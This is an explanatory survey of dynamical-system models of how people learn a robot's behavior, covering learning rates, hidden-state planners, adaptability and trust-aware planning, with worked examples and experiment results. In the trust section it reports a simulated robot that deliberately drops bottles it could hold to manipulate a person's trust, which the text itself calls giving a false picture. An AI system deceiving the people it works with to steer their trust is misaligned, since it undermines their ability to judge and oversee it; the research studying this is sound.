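# Dynamical-system models of how people learn a robot's behavior

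## A person's beliefs about a robot, treated as a state

Dynamical-system models of human learning describe how a person's beliefs about a robot change while the person watches it or works with it. The approach comes from control engineering, where a machine has a state, such as its position and speed, and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. In human-robot interaction research, the state is what the person currently believes about the robot, called the internal model. The rule that updates it after each new observation is called the learning dynamics. A planner that includes both can choose robot actions partly for their effect on the person's later beliefs. Researchers usually test these models on robot arms, joysticks with computer assistance, and self-driving cars.

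Take a person who steers an unfamiliar robot arm with hand gestures. The arm lags: it stops short of where the hand points. At first the person expects no lag and misses the target, and with practice the person learns to point past it. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built a general formulation around cases like this one. It has a physical state x, which holds the positions of the arm and of the objects around it, and an internal model θ, here the person's estimate of the lag in centimetres. (θ can equally stand for the arm's inertia, the person's goal, or a preference about how to move.) The observation o is whatever the person sees the arm do. The learning dynamics f then give

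θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), o(t))

Tian and colleagues let f depend on everything the person has seen since the start. The shorter form is enough if θ already includes everything the person has retained from the past.

The remaining part is a policy, which turns θ into actions. Most of these models use noisily rational choice, in which the probability that the person picks an action rises exponentially with its value.

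P(u_H | x, θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_H, θ))

Here u_H is the person's action and Q is its long-run value. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the person takes the better one about 73% of the time; with values 4 and 1, about 95%. Some versions multiply Q by a constant. A large constant makes the person choose the better action almost every time, while a constant near zero makes the choice nearly random. Q depends on θ, so "better" means better according to what the person believes. For example, someone who wrongly expects no lag and points straight at the target is choosing well given that belief.

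That separation lets a robot's software infer a person's beliefs from their actions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. They used each player's unassisted attempts to infer how that player thought the craft responded. The inferred physics explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and an assistant that used it helped them land. But the model kept θ fixed, so it didn't represent players correcting their mistaken beliefs.

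Tian and colleagues let θ change over time, but to do so they make the simplifying assumption that the person always acts on the current estimate as if it were correct. This rules out moving the arm a few times just to see what it does, which is probably how many people start with a new joystick.

### The robot's actions are inputs

A person cannot see lag as such. The person sees movements, and the robot makes those movements, so the robot's action u_R helps to determine o(t). The link is tightest in shared autonomy, where the executed command blends the person's input with the robot's:

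u = α·u_R + (1 − α)·u_H

Tian and colleagues used α = 0.5, so half of every command comes from the robot. The person learns from watching the arm follow the blended command.

Control engineers call a system underactuated when the controller can set only some of its variables directly. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes interaction with people as underactuated, since the robot sets its own commands but affects the person's actions only through the person's response to those commands. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, apply the idea to the person's mental state. They write the change in that state as a probability P(y(t+1) | y(t), a_R(t)), where y is the person's hidden state and a_R is the robot's action. This notation omits the observation, so the robot's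 action affects the hidden state directly.

### A learner with one number

The simplest useful f has a single number for θ and a single number for how fast it moves:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(o(t) − θ(t))

The learning rate η is the fraction of the gap between observation and belief that one observation closes. A person whose estimate is θ points the arm θ centimetres past the target, so on an honest movement the gap o − θ is the distance by which the arm misses. Suppose the arm stops 10 cm short, the person initially expects 0, and η is 0.3. The table gives the person's estimate, in centimetres, after each of four movements.

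| Lag that the person sees | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm every time | 0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 cm twice, then 10 cm | 0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 cm, but only on movements 1 and 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 cm every time | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Without exaggeration, each observed movement multiplies the error by 0.7, and the estimate comes within a centimetre of the truth after seven movements, compared with two when the robot exaggerates. The robot has to stop exaggerating after the second movement, because a third showing of 20 cm would raise the estimate to 13.1 cm and further ones would move it closer to 20 cm.

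In the third row, the second and fourth movements match what the person already expects, so o equals θ and the person's belief doesn't change. This could happen with a real robot that helps by making up the missing centimetres without telling the person, so that the arm always lands where they expect. The person then hits every target but learns nothing about the lag.

The last row is the misleading case. The estimate settles on whatever the robot consistently shows, which here is 4 cm, and more practice does not change it.

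Motor-learning experiments suggest how far to trust this arithmetic. In *Visuomotor Learning Enhanced by Augmenting Instantaneous Trajectory Error Feedback during Reaching*, Patton, Wei and colleagues (2013) had 16 adults reach for targets without seeing their arm, while a cursor showed their hand's path rotated by 30 degrees. For some of them, the display also multiplied each deviation from a straight path. Earlier work had found that people correct about 32% of an error on the next attempt, so multiplying the error by about 3.1 should in theory have produced complete correction in one trial. Doubling the error reduced the time constant of learning, roughly the number of trials needed to remove two-thirds of the removable error, from 45 to 29. Multiplying it by 3.1 did not help, with a time constant of 52. Participants in that group became more cautious within the first few trials, as if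 a very large error made them lower η. They did not swing back and forth as an overcorrecting learner would.

Each group had only four people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of both results is still informative, as is a mismatch in the speeds. Someone who removed 32% of the error on every trial would eliminate about two-thirds of it in three trials, far fewer than 45. A model with a constant η correctly predicts that moderate exaggeration helps, but not that this benefit has a limit.

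Misleading observations also work on people, even on people who know better. Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, showed reachers a cursor that always travelled 45 degrees to one side of the target, whatever the hand did. They told participants that they could not control the cursor and should ignore it. In the group with no second task, the hand nevertheless drifted the opposite way, by 10.7 degrees on average late in training. Their model is a close relative of the one-number learner:

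x(n+1) = A·x(n) + b·e(n)

In this equation, x is the learner's estimate (not the physical state), e is the error, b corresponds to η, and A is the fraction of the estimate retained from one round of four reaches to the next. For the same group, the estimated values were 0.917 for A and 0.020 for b. The drift should then level off where forgetting cancels learning, at 0.020 × 45 / (1 − 0.917), or about 10.8 degrees, which is close to the observed hand drift. When A is 1, the model reduces to the one-number learner.

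This does not establish a general value of η for robots. The simulations in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* use perfect retention and a rate of 0.3 for people who watch another person move, fifteen times Liddy and colleagues' figure. The time step also differs, from a fraction of a second in the simulations to a round of four reaches in Liddy and colleagues' work, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task and time step.

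### Teaching as planning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An ordinary robot planner uses the physical state x, but Tian and colleagues add the person's beliefs about the robot, θ, so that the state is the pair (x, θ). x changes according to physics, θ changes according to the learning dynamics, and the noisily rational policy gives the probability of each action the person might take. Because the state includes θ, nobody has to program teaching separately, and the best plan includes it whenever a better-informed person would bring the robot more reward later.

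The numbers in the table show the tradeoff. Suppose the robot receives a penalty after each movement equal to the square of the person's remaining error. Over four honest movements, the penalties are 49 + 24 + 11.8 + 5.8, or about 90.5. With two exaggerated movements followed by two honest ones, they total about 16. Suppose the robot also receives a penalty for interference, equal to w times the square of each exaggeration. This adds 200w to the second total, so exaggerating gives the lower total only if w is below about 0.37.

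Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest series of examples that drives a learning algorithm to a chosen result. The best series seemed circuitous but could vastly outperform the best available rules of thumb. However, they knew the algorithm's update rule exactly, and we don't have that knowledge of how people update their beliefs about a robot. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied human learners. They had a simulated car choose the driving examples that would reveal most about its aims to an imperfect reasoner, and they tried several assumptions about how people's reasoning is imperfect. Only some of these assumptions led to examples that made users better at predicting the car.

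A robot also cannot observe θ directly. In a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP), part of the state is visible, here x, and part is hidden, here θ. The planner keeps a probability for each possible value of θ and revises it after every action the person takes. For example, pointing 3 cm past the target is good evidence of a belief near 3. Entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p over these probabilities, measures the remaining uncertainty. Three equally likely beliefs give 1.58 bits, an 80/10/10 split gives 0.92, and certainty gives zero. Some robot actions bring little immediate reward but are worth taking because people with different beliefs would respond to them differently, and seeing the response lowers the entropy.

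Treating a person's beliefs as a state requires more computation. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that exact or nearly exact solutions become intractable as the states and actions gain dimensions. This is presumably one reason so many models represent the person with a single number.

### Reacting and learning

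Much of the earlier work on robots that affect people's behavior does not model people as learning. It usually uses a Stackelberg model, in which the robot acts first and the person chooses their best response. The robot predicts the person's response to each action it could take, then picks the action that leads to the best outcome for the robot. For example, a self-driving car can plan to merge in front of a driver because it predicts that the driver will brake rather than crash. This changes the driver's behavior but may leave their beliefs about the car unchanged.

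Putting a person back in the same situation can show whether they are only reacting to the robot or have learned to respond differently. A driver who only reacts will brake again for the same merge. If the driver instead accelerates to close the gap, the mapping from situations to actions has changed, which is a change in θ in the notation above. Sagheb and colleagues found that drivers yielded to a merging car less often in later encounters than in early ones, although the car kept planning in the same way.

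Some models describe a person with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the set of rules by which that strategy changes, such as "become defensive after the car cuts in". A model that tracks only z can follow a driver who becomes cautious after a merge, but it treats φ as constant, so it predicts the same change after the hundredth merge as after the first.

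Whether a change in the driver counts as reacting or learning therefore depends partly on what the modeller puts in the state. If θ includes both z and φ, a change in the driver's rules becomes a change in the state under a fixed f. This choice matters because a planner can anticipate only the changes that its state can represent.

### Rules that researchers have assumed

Bayesian learners hold a probability for every possible θ and multiply it by how well that θ explains the latest observation. When the uncertainty is bell-shaped, this update looks like the one-number learner's with a falling rate. If the person's initial uncertainty equals the noise in a single observation, the rates run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Gradient learners keep only a best guess and nudge it in the direction that makes the observation less surprising. The one-number learner is a gradient learner that measures surprise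 by squared error. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses a belief update of the same form, a moving average that tracks how far a driver expects a self-driving car to yield.

Threshold learners ignore surprises below a certain size. If the person with the lagging arm ignores any miss under 2 cm, practice with the arm's normal behavior improves their estimate only as far as 8.3. Only exaggerating that behavior can correct the remaining error.

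*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models trust in a robot with a linear-Gaussian rule. The next level of trust is a multiple of the current one plus a constant and random noise, and both the multiple and the constant depend on how the robot has just performed. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) assumes that after a robot action, the person learns all of that action's true payoffs with some probability and otherwise learns nothing.

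Group averages can make these rules hard to tell apart. If everyone in a group learns all at once, each with a 30% chance of doing so at every movement, the group's average belief matches the first row of the table, although no one in the group ever believed that the lag was 5.1 cm. A rule can therefore fit the group and be wrong about everyone in it, which matters for a robot working with one person. Tian and colleagues used none of these rules for their real participants, and instead fitted f to recordings of novices at the controls.

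## Two models with one hidden number: willingness to adapt, and trust

Several years before Tian and colleagues' study, robotics researchers built planners that model each person with a single hidden number. In one model, the number is the person's willingness to follow the robot's lead, which stays the same throughout a task. In the other, it is the person's trust in the robot, which rises and falls with the robot's performance.

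### Turning a table

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room and have to turn it first. If they turn it clockwise, the robot ends up facing the door and its forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the exit. If they turn it counterclockwise, the robot ends up facing away from the door and is more likely to hit something. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer to turn counterclockwise. The table rotates a little when both push the same way, but doesn't move when they push in opposite directions.

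In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed the bounded-memory adaptation model for situations like this. A mode is a complete way of doing the task, which specifies what both partners do, so the table has two modes, clockwise and counterclockwise. The person follows one mode and watches which one the robot follows. They remember only the last k steps, and take the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in that window. If the robot's mode differs from their own, they switch to it with probability α and keep their own with probability 1 − α. The model's name for α is adaptability. (A small extra probability covers random actions.)

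The limited window comes from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps planning manageable, because a planner that considered everything since the start of the task would soon have too many possible histories to handle.

The person's mode changes during the task, and α determines how quickly. Someone with an α of 0.25 has about a 58% chance of having switched after three opportunities. The planner treats α as fixed, so the robot can learn its value but cannot change it. This gives a MOMDP in which the table's angle and the recent modes are visible and α is hidden.

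The robot begins by pushing clockwise. If the person pushes the other way, this first clash carries no information about α, because the person had not yet seen what the robot was doing. From the next step on, each response to a disagreement is evidence. The planner multiplies the probability of each possible α by 1 − α if the person refuses to switch, or by α if the person gives way, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues allowed five values of α and started with all of them equally likely. Leaving out the random actions, the update gives these probabilities:

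| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| If the person gives way at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The last column is also the chance that the person gives way at the next disagreement. The probabilities don't change when the partners agree, so the robot can learn about α only by disagreeing, and on this task every disagreement delays the task by a step.

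Whether the robot should insist or yield then depends on the rewards. For the same table, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set a reward of 20 for the better goal and 15 for the worse one, and multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Suppose both goals are equally far away, and the person keeps pushing the same way if the robot gives in. Yielding now is worth 15. Insisting for one more step is worth 20 if the person gives way, and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 if they refuse and the robot yields afterwards. Insisting is therefore better when the chance of the person giving way is above about 0.23. That chance is 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two, so the robot should insist again after the first refusal and yield after the second.

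If the better goal were worth only 16, the break-even point would be 0.6, and the robot would give in at the first disagreement without ever finding out whether its partner was flexible. A planner with a very large reward for the better goal and no real penalty for disagreement would insist forever. The model of the person is the same in all three cases, so how stubborn a robot seems depends at least as much on the numbers its designers chose as on what it has inferred about its partner.

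### What people did with the table and the joystick

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested 69 people online, who pressed buttons and watched videos of the table turning. To make the worse goal attractive, the researchers told participants that the table started slightly rotated towards it, and they analysed only people who said they preferred that goal. One group worked with a robot that always pushed clockwise, so they could finish only by following it. Another group used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles and the robot learns the person's preference from their demonstrations. The third group's robot used the adaptation model with a window of three steps.

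Nikolaidis and colleagues report that 13 of the 23 people in the third group (57%) ended up turning the table the better way, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. The direction of this difference isn't surprising, since cross-training is meant to make the robot adopt the person's preference. A more informative result is that the other 10 people in the third group kept to their own way and still finished the task, because the robot adapted to them.

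Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The groups did not differ significantly on two statements about satisfaction and working well together. The adaptive robot's trust ratings were not lower than those for cross-training by more than half a point on a five-point scale. So the adaptive robot redirected about half of its partners without a detectable loss of trust, at least over two short trials on a screen.

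An earlier pilot study with 30 people used a window of one step, and in 23% of the samples the person and the robot behaved like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. The person gave way just as the robot did, then went back to their original direction, which was also the direction the robot had pushed on the previous step. With k = 1 this return counts as giving way, so the estimate of α went up even though the person was resisting. With k = 3 the same sequence lowers the estimate. But the number of states grows exponentially with k, so a longer window takes more computation, and it also makes the robot slower to respond when a person really does change course.

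The second test used a real robot arm. In shared autonomy, a person's preference is harder to infer because a forward push on the joystick is compatible with several goals. The planner in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore kept a joint probability over α and the person's current goal. It used the joystick input only as evidence about the person, so only the robot's action moved the arm. This is more extreme than the half-and-half blending of commands that Tian and colleagues used.

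It also removes the main reason to yield, because an arm that ignores the joystick can still reach its goal, whereas a table doesn't move while its carriers disagree. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the robot appeared to be heading for a different goal from the person's. The reward was 11 for the better goal and 10 for the other. Ignoring discounting, three steps of open disagreement add up to a penalty of 0.96, just under the one-point difference between the goals, so a fourth makes insisting worse than yielding. The penalty is smaller when the robot's movement is ambiguous, so the robot can move straight ahead for a while, with little penalty, to see what the person does. In simulations, this also brought even some users with an α of 0 to the robot's goal, because they had pushed forward at first and the arm was already close to that goal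 by the time the planner had inferred that they were stubborn.

In the experiment, 51 participants each used the joystick to clear two bottles off a table three times. They chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then declared the other one optimal. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the robot's bottle in the final trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. With a robot that only assisted, 15 of 17 took their own preferred bottle every time. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than trust in a robot that always went to its own bottle (p = 0.010) but not significantly different from trust in the purely assisting one.

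Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from these figures. The experimenters simply designated one bottle as better, so the gain in "performance" is one point for each person who changed their mind. Also, Nikolaidis and colleagues told people in the adaptive and assisting groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they do not report giving this warning to the group whose robot always acted regardless of their inputs. That group's lower trust may come partly from not having been warned. The adaptation rates are more reliable, since the adaptive and assisting groups received the same warning, and only one of the people who changed their preference gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

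Trust is the stated reason for having these robots yield, but neither planner includes trust as a variable. The table planner yields to get the table out of the room, and the arm's planner yields to avoid a penalty whose size the designers chose. The experiments measure trust only through questionnaires that people fill in afterwards, as do later experiments on lane merging.

### Trust as part of the state

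Chen and colleagues make trust a variable in the planner itself. Their robot clears a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object by hand. The upper part of the table below gives the team's reward for each outcome.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
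| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of letting the robot continue, if the person thinks it succeeds 50% of the time | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| Same, at 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| Same, at 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The percentages follow from their model of the person, which has two stages. Trust θ, on a scale from 1 to 7, first determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with a particular object:

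b = S(c·θ + d)

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and c and d are constants fitted separately for each kind of object. The person then compares the expected reward of letting the robot continue with the zero reward for stepping in, in the noisily rational way:

P(let the robot continue) = S(b·r_success + (1 − b)·r_failure)

For a bottle, it hardly matters what the person believes, because a dropped bottle costs nothing. For the glass, the chance of being allowed to continue goes from 5% to 86% as the person's estimate of success goes from 50% to 90%. (At 90% the glass comes out highest of the three because it has the largest reward for success. With the fitted constants, which allow people to expect less success with a glass than with a bottle, the model has them stepping in most often for the glass.)

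Trust changes after every object by the linear-Gaussian rule from the previous section, with separate coefficients for each kind of object and outcome. Chen and colleagues fitted these coefficients to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and answered a four-item trust questionnaire after each object. Successes raised trust, especially when it was low, and failures lowered it, especially when it was high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

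A linear rule can produce this pattern by itself. For example, with invented numbers, a success could change trust from θ to 0.8θ + 1.4, which equals θ + 0.2(7 − θ). This is the one-number learner from the previous section with a learning rate of 0.2 and an "observation" of 7. A success then raises trust by 0.8 from a level of 3, but by only 0.2 from a level of 6. If a failure works like an observation of 1 with a learning rate of 0.3, it lowers trust by 0.6 from a level of 3 and by 1.5 from a level of 6.

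The fit provides only thin evidence that trust matters for people's choices. A version of the model in which the person's beliefs about the robot never change had a log-likelihood of −156.40, against −153.37 for the version with trust, which has at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to compare models, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, which would leave the two about level. Chen and colleagues point to the large differences between users. The case for the model therefore rests more on the results when a robot used it.

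That robot takes the bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass, an order no one programmed. People seldom stop it from taking a bottle even when they don't trust it, so it can show three successes at no risk and reach for the glass when the person is most likely to allow it. During the experiments, the robot had no access to the questionnaire answers and had to estimate trust from its own results and from whether the person stepped in. It was compared with a short-sighted robot whose planner assumed that people's beliefs stay constant. That robot started with the glass because it offered the largest reward.

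Online, 201 people worked with one robot or the other, and the team's total reward was significantly higher with the planner that included trust (p = 0.006). People stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, with a real robot and ten people in each group, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. This result was also significant (p = 0.004), although the percentages are rough because the groups were small.

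Average trust, however, did not develop significantly differently in the two groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this to early successes raising trust more than later ones. People who let the short-sighted robot take the glass first saw it succeed at the hardest task, and their trust jumped, which offset, in the average, the people who had stopped it. So the better planner's advantage was that people had already seen several successes when it went for the glass.

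Neither experiment had a third robot that always took the easy objects first without estimating trust, so it is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from estimating it. Such a robot might have done just as well with partners who mostly started out wary. Estimating trust should matter more when people start at different levels, because the planner can go straight for the glass with someone who already trusts it.

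*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) reuses this general structure. A robot runs into incidents while carrying out a task, and a person may take over when trust is low. Trust then changes with the type of incident, whether the person took over, and how well the robot handled it.

### When more trust makes the team worse

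In both experiments the robot never dropped anything, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust could only help. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average and stepping in is worth zero, so the team does best if the person does not trust the robot with the glass.

The planner initially had the robot reach for the glass first, before any successes had raised the person's trust. Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot now reaches for the can first, as a test. If the person steps in, trust is evidently low, and the robot can go for the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it continue, the planner treats trust as high, and the robot deliberately drops the bottles to make the person likely to intervene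 when it reaches for the glass.

With the lower bottle reward, dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in at the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to make the person about 38 percentage points more likely to step in.

For comparison, they computed a policy that maximizes trust instead of reward. It starts with the glass because people are most likely to step in at the beginning, and so won't see the failure, and because a failure reduces trust less when there is little trust to lose. It then concentrates on building trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximizes the team's reward. The difference is statistically solid but amounts to about one bottle, and no people took part. The comparison does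 illustrate the logical point that a planner designed to maximize trust will produce worse results for the team whenever trust doesn't match ability. These simulations cannot settle whether people would react to staged failures as the fitted rule predicts.

### What a single number leaves out

In the first model, α works much like a learning rate, since it sets how readily a person changes after seeing the robot disagree. Trust is closer to an internal model, because it summarizes what the person believes about the robot's abilities. This gives the two planners different reasons to accept a short-term loss. The table-carrying robot gives up a step to find out whether its partner is flexible. The table-clearing robot can likewise test someone's trust by reaching for the can, but it can also accept a smaller reward now to change that trust.

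Treating α as fixed is a problem when people work with the robot again. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do the table task in two parts. They expected that if the robot gave in to stubborn people, those people would trust it more and be more willing to follow it next time. Trust did rise clearly during the first part among people who had refused to switch, but only 13% of them switched in the second part. The share of all participants who reached the better goal rose only from 47% to 53%. Those who had refused to switch had also become more confident in their own ability. In the first part, people with more initial trust and less confidence in themselves had been more likely to follow the robot, so the two changes may have worked against each other.

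A further experiment suggests that the robot's yielding had taught people that it would give way if they insisted. Fifty-eight people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where one of the two had to step aside. Only 21% of those who had insisted on their own way with the table gave way in the hallway, compared with 50% of those who had followed the robot. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

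If α were a fixed trait that people carry from task to task, those who had followed the robot with the table should have given way in the hallway more often than people in general. In a separate group of 65 who did only the hallway task, 48% gave way. People who had followed the robot with the table were hardly above that figure, while people who had made it yield were far below it. The experience with the table therefore seems to have made people less willing to give way overall, most likely because some of them had learned that the robot backs down. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two samples were recruited separately and some people also mentioned a rule about walking on the right. A planner with a fixed α accounts for the worse outcome of yielding in the current task, but it cannot represent the further disadvantage that the partner will insist in later ones.

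The number also depends on how the robot communicates its goal. When Nikolaidis and colleagues let the robot speak, they added a second hidden number for each person, compliance, which is the chance of following a spoken command. In their experiment with 151 people, 60% switched to the better goal when the robot only pushed, and 100% did when it could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." In a third version, the robot could say that it thought it knew the best way to do the task, and the planner was designed on the assumption that this statement would change α itself. There, 79% switched, which was not significantly more than 60%, and several people doubted that the robot knew better. Someone who ignores a push may still be willing to follow a spoken request, so a low α is a poor guide to whether that person can be persuaded.

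A single number for trust similarly fails to separate the robot's different abilities. Success with plastic bottles raises the same θ that governs what the person expects with the wine glass, although gripping a bottle is weak evidence about gripping a glass. This is harmless when the robot can handle every object, and it is why the easy-first strategy works. But if the robot were good with bottles and bad with glasses, the same strategy would lead people to let it handle a glass and break it. Chen and colleagues say that a trust measure with several dimensions might be more accurate, and note that their model assumes the robot's abilities never change.

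Chen and colleagues assume that trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems, because people working towards the same goal as a robot won't expect it to deceive them. A robot that drops bottles on purpose relies on that assumption but also gives people a reason to abandon it. Someone who noticed might conclude that the robot is capable but deceptive, and a single trust score from 1 to 7 can't represent both judgments.

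A person who sees a robot accidentally drop a bottle may decide that the robot is clumsy in general, or only that this bottle was too heavy for it. A single trust score records both conclusions as the same loss of trust. The game-theoretic model by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues avoids this by letting the person learn about one robot action at a time.

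## A robot that fails on purpose to show what it cannot do

In the game-theoretic model that Nikolaidis and colleagues published in 2017, a person and a robot clear the same table several times. The table holds two bottles of water and two blue cups. The robot can put bottles in a red bin. The person can put cups in a blue bin, move any bin, or empty the bottles. The team scores one point for each object that ends up in a bin.

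The person doesn't know two things about the robot. First, its software doesn't have the location of a green bin, so when the arm reaches for a bottle, it may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the blue bin off the table, along with the cups. Second, the robot can't lift the bottle farthest from its base when that bottle is full, because the load at full stretch exceeds its motors' limits. If it tries, the control software stops the arm.

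The robot's planner has both facts in the form of a payoff matrix, which gives the team's score for each pair of actions:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Clears the cups and moves the bin | Clears the cups, moves the bin and empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person's internal model is also a matrix, but its entries may be wrong. The robot moves first, and the person chooses the best reply according to their own version of that row. At the start, they clear the cups whatever the robot does, since they have no reason to move a bin or empty a bottle.

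Each time the robot plays a row, the person learns all of that row's true payoffs with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. (In the table-turning model, α was the chance of switching to the robot's whole plan.) Someone who sees the blue bin fall while the robot reaches for the near bottle may learn to move the bin next time, but under this rule they learn nothing about the far bottle.

The robot can therefore teach its partner about the far bottle only by trying to lift it and failing. The failure is deliberate in that the planner predicts it, but the robot really cannot lift the bottle. The simulated robot of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, drops bottles it could have held, which gives people a false picture of its grip.

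### When the person learns, and whether the robot can tell

Nikolaidis and colleagues analyse three versions of the model:

- The person learns as soon as the robot commits to an action, in time to give the right reply in the same round. The score then shows whether they learned.
- The person learns from the outcome, after acting. The robot finds out before the next round, for example by asking.
- The person learns from the outcome, but the robot finds out only by playing the row again and watching the reply.

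The last version is the hardest to plan for. Each row can be in one of three conditions: the robot has never played it, the robot has played it but hasn't yet seen the right reply, or the robot has seen the right reply. In the second condition, the chance of a right reply on the next attempt stays at α, because another wrong reply shows only that the person had not learned the row before, and the new attempt gives them another chance to learn it. With m robot actions there are 3^m combinations of these conditions, or 27 for the matrix above and about 3.5 billion for 20 actions.

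Planning is much easier when the robot can tell what the person has learned. Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that once the person knows a row, the best policy keeps playing it until the end. (If they know several, it plays the one that pays most.)

To see why, suppose the person knows a row that yields R₂, and the robot could try an unfamiliar row that yields C₁ now and R₁ once the person knows it. When people learn from outcomes, trying the unfamiliar row gives up R₂ − C₁ in the current round. If n rounds remain after that, the expected gain is α·n·(R₁ − R₂). The gain shrinks as rounds pass while the loss stays the same, so if switching is worthwhile now, it would have been more worthwhile one round earlier. Switching before the person knew the familiar row would have lost even less, because that row wasn't yet yielding its full reward. An optimal plan therefore tries the better row first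 and never reaches a point where switching is worthwhile. In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis explains informally that the robot should take the high-reward action early, despite the initial loss, so that there is time to benefit from it.

The planner then has to search only the situation in which the person hasn't learned anything yet, because once the person knows a row, the rest of the game is worth that row's best payoff times the number of rounds left. The planner compares m rows in each of T rounds, so its computing time grows in proportion to m times T, written O(mT). With 20 rows and three rounds, it makes about 60 comparisons.

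### Three rounds at the table

Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0.9, because they expected most participants to learn from seeing an outcome. After one failure with both bottles, the person knows what to do with probability 0.9, and after two with probability 0.99. The expected scores over three rounds, when the robot has to infer what the person has learned, are:

| Robot's plan | What one outcome can teach | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
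|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every time | That row only | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Near bottle, then both twice | Every row | 1 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 8.56 |
| Near bottle, then both twice | That row only | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Near bottle every time | That row only | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every time | Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A planner that assumes one demonstration teaches everything starts with the near bottle, because that earns a point in the first round and seems to lose none later. The plan's expected score is 8.56 points, but if people learn one row at a time, it earns only 4.6, less than the team would get if the robot did nothing.

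When the robot fails on purpose, the team loses the two points it would have got if the robot had idled, and it needs later rounds to make up the loss. Over two rounds, idling is worth 4 points and going for both bottles only 3.6. Failing on purpose can be the best plan only if the task has at least three rounds, and with exactly three it beats idling only if α is above about 0.63.

The wrong assumption matters less in longer tasks. The planner that starts with the near bottle begins the useful lesson one round late and so loses about three points, whatever the task's length. That loss averages about one point per round over three rounds, but only 0.03 per round over a hundred.

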